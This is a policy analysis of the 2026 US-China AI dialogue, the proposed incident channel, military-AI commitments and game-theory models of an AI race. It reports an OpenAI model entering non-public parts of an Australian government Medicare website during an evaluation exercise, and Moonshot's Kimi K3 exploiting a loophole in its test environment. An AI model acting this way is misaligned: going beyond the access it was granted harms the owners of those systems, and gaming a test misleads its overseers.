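The White House summed up Trump's mid-May 2026 visit to Beijing in a May 17 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which presents the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter who had asked about AI that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

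Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that they meant different things by stability. "Washington came away advertising deals," she wrote, while Beijing advertised a doctrine. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the contributing specialists were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would produce.

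Little more became public until July 21, when Reuters reported plans for the first official AI dialogue under Trump. Four days earlier, China had announced AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). American models were still ahead, so that fear was at best part of the explanation.

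### The talks of September 20

The two sides discussed AI in New York on September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. All four handled trade, and AI was one topic alongside tariffs and minerals.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

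The Chinese account was much shorter. It described exchanges on trade in some detail and added that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). It did not mention the American proposal, and Beijing had not yet indicated whether it would accept it.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

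Beijing did accept, at least in outline, during Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House published its version late on September 25 in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

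The two texts match on the main points. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in three details:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
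| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout. If the governments could not describe an agreement about a word in the same way, they may also remember their less precise understandings differently.

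Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on the Chinese list. It also records a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The governments might therefore discuss an incident involving a military AI system through a different channel from one involving a commercial model, but neither has explained how the two channels would work together.

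The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. On September 28, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

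### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, the text of which the Treasury released. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also said either country could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models".

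These are American expectations, and China's public summary of the September agreement does not list testing or human judgment as subjects. Bessent warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An exchange on testing would still be useful, and it might be easier to arrange than anything else on Bessent's list. CAISI and AISI already publish some of their results on Chinese models, and Concordia AI has published tests of DeepSeek's models. Officials could compare methods without handing over a model. But the best tests of whether a model can build a weapon contain information about how to build one, so the two sides would probably have to leave those tests out.

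### The Shenzhen meeting of November 19

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to map out an action plan for what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two men did not go into what superintelligence means.

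In public, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if the guardrails are few and bilateral. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

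It is unclear whether this conversation was the exchange both governments had promised for November. Two days before the meeting, neither had announced a separate date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unresolved issues Reuters lists for that meeting are about tariffs, including what happens to the current truce. As of December 5, neither government had published rules for the incident channel.

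### Whether humans must be involved in military decisions

The most striking claim about Shenzhen came a day later. On November 20 Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He put it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

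- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules are very different. A rule covering "any military decisions" would apply to a program that schedules aircraft repairs. A rule about launching a "major military operation" is satisfied once a general orders the operation, even if software then picks every target. A human launched the AI-assisted American strikes on Iran, so they would comply with the loosest version of the rule however little time officers had to review each target.

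It is unclear which military actions count as "major". A single drone strike might not, although it could kill a senior commander and start a war. A ship's defenses may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person can react. Bessent also complained in the interview about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but he did not say whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as major. "Involved" is also unclear because it could describe an officer who approves each target or one who switches the system on in the morning.

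A promise to involve a human in major operations might not require either country to change anything, because it is consistent with both the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and China's narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban.

There is little evidence that the leaders agreed to even this much. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that sets no rule for armed forces. China cannot be held to wording that only an American official has published. Still, Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent described, since Chinese diplomats have told the United Nations for years that humans should control weapons.

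The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is stronger on each of these points. It names one decision, and both governments published it. Trump and Xi could have repeated and extended it, for example to nuclear early warning. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did announce agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

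### International declarations on military AI

Other countries have tried to define responsible military use of AI. Four declarations since 2023 have attracted wide support, but none is legally binding.

| Declaration | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and keep humans accountable | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Test systems, have senior officials review the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves | Wrote it | Did not join |
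| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep human control over nuclear decisions and appropriate human involvement in the use of force | Joined | Did not join |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons, with clear chains of command | Did not join | Did not join |

China has joined only the earliest and vaguest of the four international declarations on military AI. The United States joined the three issued during Biden's presidency but declined the one issued under Trump, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed at A Coruña, Spain.

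In September 2024, China declined to accept the Seoul text, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include early-warning and intelligence systems, which the narrower Lima statement leaves out. China accepted the Lima statement two months later. It may have objected to the Seoul text's content or simply to a process led by American allies, but an American negotiator who wants to extend the Lima statement to these systems should expect resistance.

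In February 2026 both governments turned down the A Coruña declaration, a written text that made humans responsible for AI weapons. Nine months later, Bessent described a less detailed oral understanding on much the same subject as one of the main achievements of the president's trip. A bilateral promise may suit Trump better because he opposes global rules, and two countries can negotiate more easily than 85. The promise would still have to be written down before anyone could compare it with what the armed forces do.

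### How the incident channel would have to work

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and companies would have to do much of the work. A warning has to go through several steps, and a delay at any of them holds up the rest. An AI company first has to notice that its model has done something dangerous and tell its government. Officials there decide whether the event is serious enough to report. If it is, they warn the other government, whose officials have to believe the warning and act on it.

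An incident from June 2026 shows how this could go wrong. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

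Australia is an American ally. Suppose that the website had belonged to China's national health insurance agency and that the channel had already existed.

OpenAI was in the best position to detect what the model was doing, because it was running the exercise and could examine the records. The Chinese agency might have seen only unusual requests from a server abroad. It could not have told whether they came from a criminal, an American spy agency or a test that had gone wrong.

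No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to report that its model has broken into a foreign computer. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A breach of a statistics website would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California's emergency services office, and nothing in the channel's published terms connects that office to Beijing.

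Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that amount to national security events. American officials might reasonably decide that this incident did not qualify if they knew that the model had reached only unpublished statistics. Chinese officials would see it differently, because they would know that an American company had entered a government system but not why. OpenAI's Pentagon contract would make an innocent explanation harder to believe. A threshold based only on damage would therefore leave out incidents that do little harm but look like an attack.

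According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A useful warning to Beijing would include which system the model had entered, when it did so, whether OpenAI had stopped it, and how the Chinese agency could recognize its traffic. The American government might hesitate to share some of this. If the model had used an unknown flaw in common software, describing the flaw would help China repair its website but also give Chinese hackers a way into American systems that had not yet installed a fix. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

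It is also unclear who would send the message. Bessent led the talks, but the Treasury is not an obvious place to base technical staff who can respond to an alert overnight. On September 25 Trump said that Bessent would not become his "AI czar". He planned to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but gave no details of how they would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

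Beijing would need to pass the warning to the health agency, which could fix the security flaw and check whether the American account matched its own records. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. It would be fairly convincing if it came within a day, before they had found the breach themselves, but a warning in September about an event in June would look like an excuse. China requires network operators to report serious security incidents within hours, so if the agency had noticed the breach, Beijing could have spent most of the summer investigating before it heard from Washington.

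The Medicare case is also relatively easy, because OpenAI was running the model itself. If a criminal in a third country used the published weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, Zhipu would have no way of knowing. Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents "involving its models", and it is unclear whether such an attack would count. The hospital would probably notice first, so for open-weight models a question from the victim's government might be more useful than a warning from the developer's government.

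### What remains undecided about the channel

The published texts settle almost none of these points. The last column gives examples of rules that would.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count | "Serious" ones; no published definition | A list of events, such as any unauthorized entry by a model into the other country's government systems |
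| Who staffs the line | No named office on either side | One office in each capital, open at all hours, with technical staff |
| How fast a warning must go out | "Promptly" in the American account; no deadline | A first notice within 24 hours of detection, with details later |
| Whether companies must report | No duty tied to the channel | A law in each country that requires developers to report the listed events |
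| What the recipient does | Nothing published | A duty to acknowledge the message and ask questions before responding |

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a model for a clear threshold. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement defined which incidents required notice, so officials did not have to judge how serious each one was. AI incidents are more varied and harder to list, but the United States and China could begin with two or three types and add more.

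Even with a direct line, one government may not answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel might be more reliable if technical staff routinely used it for small incidents, because refusing to answer would then be more unusual and less useful as a political gesture.

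The lack of a duty on companies is probably the most important of the five gaps. A well-staffed line would not have helped in June if OpenAI had told nobody in Washington. Each government could close this gap without negotiating with the other.

### What companies did around the talks

The September texts give companies no role in the dialogue or the channel, but companies have been close to the talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. This gave Nvidia, which has a large interest in chip sales, access to both presidents, even though Greer had kept chip controls out of the New York talks. JPMorgan did not take part in those talks but lent its headquarters for them because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan.

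The American side considered giving AI developers a larger role. Before the September talks, Nikkei reported that Washington intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to Stanciuc. Direct contact between security teams would be faster than passing messages through two governments, but it would be legally risky for the companies because Washington now closely watches their dealings with China. Neither government's list of September outcomes includes the idea.

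Companies have been able to take a larger part in unofficial meetings, often called Track 2 dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the American companies were talking to people who could advise the Chinese government but did not build the leading Chinese products.

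Scientists have gone further than officials in some of these meetings. At one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This would limit how fast AI develops as well as how it is used, and no official US-China text contains anything like it. The participants could agree to it partly because they did not have to enforce it.

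Chinese companies sometimes take part in these discussions. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, spoke at the US-China Hong Kong Forum, which Chen and Chen describe in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must be restricted*. He said Washington had adopted a Silicon Valley belief that winners crush their rivals, and that this might not hold for countries. Christopher Nixon Cox of the Richard Nixon Foundation called biological weapons an obvious area for cooperation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought rules on military AI could be common ground, but that US-China tension made cooperation "logically difficult".

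Such meetings could especially help with the incident channel. Engineers from OpenAI and Zhipu could work through an invented case, such as a breach of a Chinese health website, to learn which facts the other side would need in the first hour. They would not have to reveal a real vulnerability or commit their governments to anything. Officials could then use the results to write the missing definitions.

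## Why the two governments have not agreed on more

Both governments say people should stay in control of AI, but they have agreed to almost nothing that would restrict what either country builds. One reason is that each could gain by developing AI faster than the other. There are also political reasons. The two countries start from different positions, suspect each other's motives and disagree about who should write the rules.

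### A simple model of the race

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. Two countries each choose to develop AI slowly or fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins. A disaster leaves both with 0, and its probability is 5% if both go slowly and 30% if either goes fast.

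If both go slowly, each has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and then a 50% chance of winning 100, which is worth 47.5 on average. The same method gives the other three results. Each number is what a country gets from the choice in its row:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 47.5 | 0 |
| Go fast | 70 | 35 |

Each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 35. Each would have got 47.5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

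A higher risk of disaster can remove the incentive to cheat. If racing carries a disaster risk above 52.5%, racing alone is worth less than the 47.5 each country gets from mutual restraint, so neither gains by breaking it. But a country that holds back while its rival races still gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes this a coordination game.

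When the risk of disaster is lower, the countries need some way to catch cheating. Suppose the risk is 30%, and the rival has a probability *d* of noticing in time and going fast too. A country that cheats gets 35 if the rival notices and 70 if it doesn't, or 70 − 35*d* on average. It gains nothing by cheating when *d* is at least 0.64, so an agreement can hold even if a third of violations would go unnoticed.

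### When one country is ahead

The example changes if one country has an 80% chance of winning when both go at the same speed:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 76 | 19 |
| Both go fast | 56 | 14 |
| Goes fast alone | 70 | 70 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | None | 0.91 |

The leader no longer gains by cheating, because mutual restraint already gives it a payoff of 76, but it would still race if it expected the follower to race. The follower has much less to lose, since restraint gives it a payoff of only 19 and undetected cheating gives it 70. It therefore holds back only if the leader would catch at least 91% of violations in time.

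That figure holds only if a follower racing alone is sure to overtake the leader. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, so its developers might fail to pass even a slow-moving American leader. If racing alone gave the follower only an even chance of winning, a detection rate of about 0.76 would be enough to deter cheating. If the chance were below 27%, the follower would have no reason to cheat.

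The leader could also encourage the follower to hold back by giving it benefits worth 15 for as long as both complied. The detection rate needed would then fall for the follower and rise for the leader, to 0.64 for each. Both would still be better off than in a race.

### What published models add

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

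If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. In the model, two fully hostile teams face a 67% chance of disaster when capabilities vary as widely as precautions can. Halving the hostility lowers the chance to 42%, and increasing the number of fully hostile teams to five raises it to 83%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can increase the risk. The same two hostile teams face only a 50% risk if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can change speed at any time, so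 they can respond if they see a rival accelerate. An agreement between governments would work more like the second model, so it would benefit from openness.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed rate while two developers choose how far to get ahead of it. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so two identical pairs of rivals could behave differently. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model to describe companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

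Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled countries directly. Acceleration by either country imposes a shared cost on both. If the expected gain from getting ahead is larger than that cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, so it leaves out the case where the country that is behind has less to lose. Abraham and colleagues list this as a subject for later work.

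Their model does give second place some value. If the loser in the even-odds example above kept 40 instead of nothing, mutual restraint would be worth 66.5 and cheating 70, and a 17% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Much of the pressure to race therefore comes from the belief that the loser gets nothing.

The example also treats a disaster as no worse than losing. Several recent works reject that assumption. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states that care most about survival face a trust dilemma, in which each does better to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable. In the even-odds example, counting disaster as −100 makes restraint stable at a 30% risk without any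 detection. With 80/20 odds, it lowers the detection rate the follower needs from 0.91 to 0.46.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers both the gap between the countries and the cost of disaster. It describes four "worlds". In the first, both countries pause. In the second, both race. In the third, they would pause if they trusted each other. In the fourth, called "Subversion", the leader prefers to pause but the follower sees a chance to overtake, which resembles the 80/20 case. The paper argues that a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly recognize the danger of losing control of AI. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on building AI far beyond human ability.

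*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides the most detailed model of a follower's position. In its main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. However, the follower's compute keeps growing during a pause. If the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. An agreement that is safe at the start can therefore become unsafe even if both sides keep it.

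Gan finds that a detection rate of about 32% would deter cheating, half the figure in the even-odds example. Gan uses the same calculation but assumes that a cheater gains less from success and loses more from failure. These payoffs are as much a matter of judgment as the ones above, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of two of the main values behind them. Gan also questions whether overtaking a paused leader would decide the race. In one run of the model, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

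People may not follow these incentives closely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Different groups faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support the hypothesis that the level of risk would affect participants' choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind mattered more. The behavior of participants in a game is weak evidence of how presidents would act, and the risk in this game fell on the individual player, not on both. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that better evidence of danger would be enough to stop a race.

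### Unequal positions and different views of the risk

Chinese companies are behind American ones, so they have less reason to accept a limit that preserves the current ranking. They also have less experience with the most dangerous models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans are debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks".

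Such a difference in perception could by itself prevent an agreement. To accept one, a country that thinks racing carries a 10% risk of disaster, rather than 30%, would need to expect a 94% chance that violations would be detected, even if it had a 50% chance of winning the race.

Chinese developers, however, are already seeing some of these problems. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, and that DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that AI agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy". China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control. The two countries' views of the risk are probably closer than their public arguments suggest, though Chinese officials may still think the worst dangers are further off.

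### Containment and the fear of losing a lead

Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. Chinese scholars who favor cooperation share part of this complaint. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates American policy, and that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if each side treats every advance by the other as a loss (first essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

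Officials in Beijing can reasonably ask whether a safety limit proposed by an American is another restriction aimed at China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American concern shifted around 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular. Washington then restricted chip exports to China on those grounds.

However, the people asking for limits in 2026 have also asked for limits on themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own training, and the US administration has reportedly held back unreleased American models. Neither step would make sense if the only purpose were to contain China. Washington could argue this more convincingly by proposing rules that clearly bind American companies first.

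Americans have the opposite worry, that a limit would make them lose their lead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei called for a slower pace that month, but even he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how much they value AI in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

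A limit that both countries kept would preserve the American lead, and in the 80/20 example the leader does better under mutual restraint than by racing. This answers the objection only if China complies, which Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, doubts. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out his case that Beijing is very unlikely to accept meaningful constraints, that nobody could verify them, and that China would probably break them.

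It is reasonable to doubt that a follower with a large incentive to cheat would comply. But the models require only a sufficient chance of detecting cheating, so verification is not impossible just because detection is uncertain. Secrecy lowers that chance, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

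### Chips and open weights

According to Roytburg, Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests at the September summit, but the American side kept them out of the AI talks. Chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer in exchange for restraint, like the payment in the example above, but they would also help Chinese developers catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

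Chip controls both help and hinder an agreement. They make a secret Chinese advance slower and easier for the United States to respond to, but they give China less to gain from keeping to the deal and add to the suspicion that the United States is trying to contain China.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the solution is to handle chips and safety separately. They note that even McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, says these would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Separating the two is plausible for sharing test methods, which requires little of either government. It is much less plausible for a limit on the pace of AI development, because Beijing would be accepting a second restriction on its developers while the chip controls stayed in place.

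Open-weight models are another obstacle to agreement. China's developers have used them to spread their technology at home and abroad, so MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict these models as an attack on its competitiveness. Washington is also poorly placed to apply such pressure, because in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it praised the "geostrategic value" of open models and promised to support American ones.

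To get around this, Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests requiring American cloud providers and model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed US safety certification before they host it. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Most businesses get their models through such services, so the requirement would give developers a reason to test before release. It would do little to stop a criminal who copied the weights from a site in another country. If the rule covered only foreign models, Beijing could fairly call it a trade barrier.

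### Global rules and rival forums

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). A few hours later, appearing with Trump at the White House, Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control.

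This disagreement is older than the current talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, identifies three obstacles: commercial competition, the role of the United Nations, and the values that rules should reflect. China wants the UN at the center of AI governance because it can count on support there from many developing countries.

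Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out bilateral arrangements such as the incident channel. Roytburg thinks the American proposal for that channel suggests that the administration's private diplomacy differs somewhat from its public position.

Each side is building groups that leave the other out. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 to develop common testing methods, does not include China. Members of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, have also discussed a US-led coalition on AI rules.

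Separate forums could define a safe model differently, so a developer that passed one set of tests might fail the other. The forums also give each government an audience that rewards it for criticizing its rival. But membership in one group does not prevent cooperation elsewhere. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the Chinese organization and any G7 coalition, if they proceed at all, stay separate from the bilateral talks.

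### Divisions inside each country

Two-player models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies, but American developers also race one another and disagree about what to ask Washington for. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's September call to pace AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for such pacing.

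Other executives want something different. Zuckerberg and Delangue defend open models, and Nvidia has sought permission to sell chips to China.

China has even more developers to coordinate. Thorbecke cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, though only a few are near the frontier. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, additional competitors usually increase the danger. A government can overcome disagreement among its companies by passing a law, so this obstacle is less serious than distrust between the two states. But a promise by either president means little until his government has bound the developers who object to it.

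The governments are divided internally too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. In China, at least nine bodies have an interest, including the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the PLA, and none has clear authority to assess frontier risks. If neither side has an agency that can set a threshold and test models against it, diplomats cannot settle the technical details of an agreement.

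### What the talks should aim for

Analysts disagree about how much the dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander compared several proposals in July, before the incident channel existed. From the least to the most ambitious, the main ones are:

| Proposal | What the talks would produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Regular sharing of test methods and safeguards, with no commitments | Leaves the incentive to race in place |
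| Parallel action (Sheehan) | Each country improves safety for its own reasons and tells the other what it learns | Does not cover steps a country would take only if its rival did too |
| Red lines and crisis management (Triolo) | Agreed limits on particular dangers, and a way to handle incidents | The two sides must agree on definitions and on who crossed a line |
| Some constraints on both sides (McGuire) | Safety agreements that limit Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities | Needs verification that McGuire himself doubts is possible |

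MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out chips, China's access to American models and any pressure on open weights. They also want senior officials to bring specialists with them, because mismatched delegations had turned the 2024 Geneva meeting toward politics and trade. Trade negotiators led both teams at the September talks, contrary to this advice.

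Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls a similar approach "parallel." Neither country would make its safety work conditional on what the other did. Leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so each country's progress on this matters more than whether both adopt the same measures (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the best example of parallel action. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each country already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of these weapons. The same approach could work for protecting model weights from criminals, which each developer already has reason to do. It could not produce a long pause in development, because in the simple model a country that slows down alone gets the worst result.

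Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to set red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state groups. The incident channel is a first step toward the crisis management he describes. Some of these red lines would be much harder to agree on than others. Neither country wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, but a discussion of model theft would begin with a dispute about the facts, because Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

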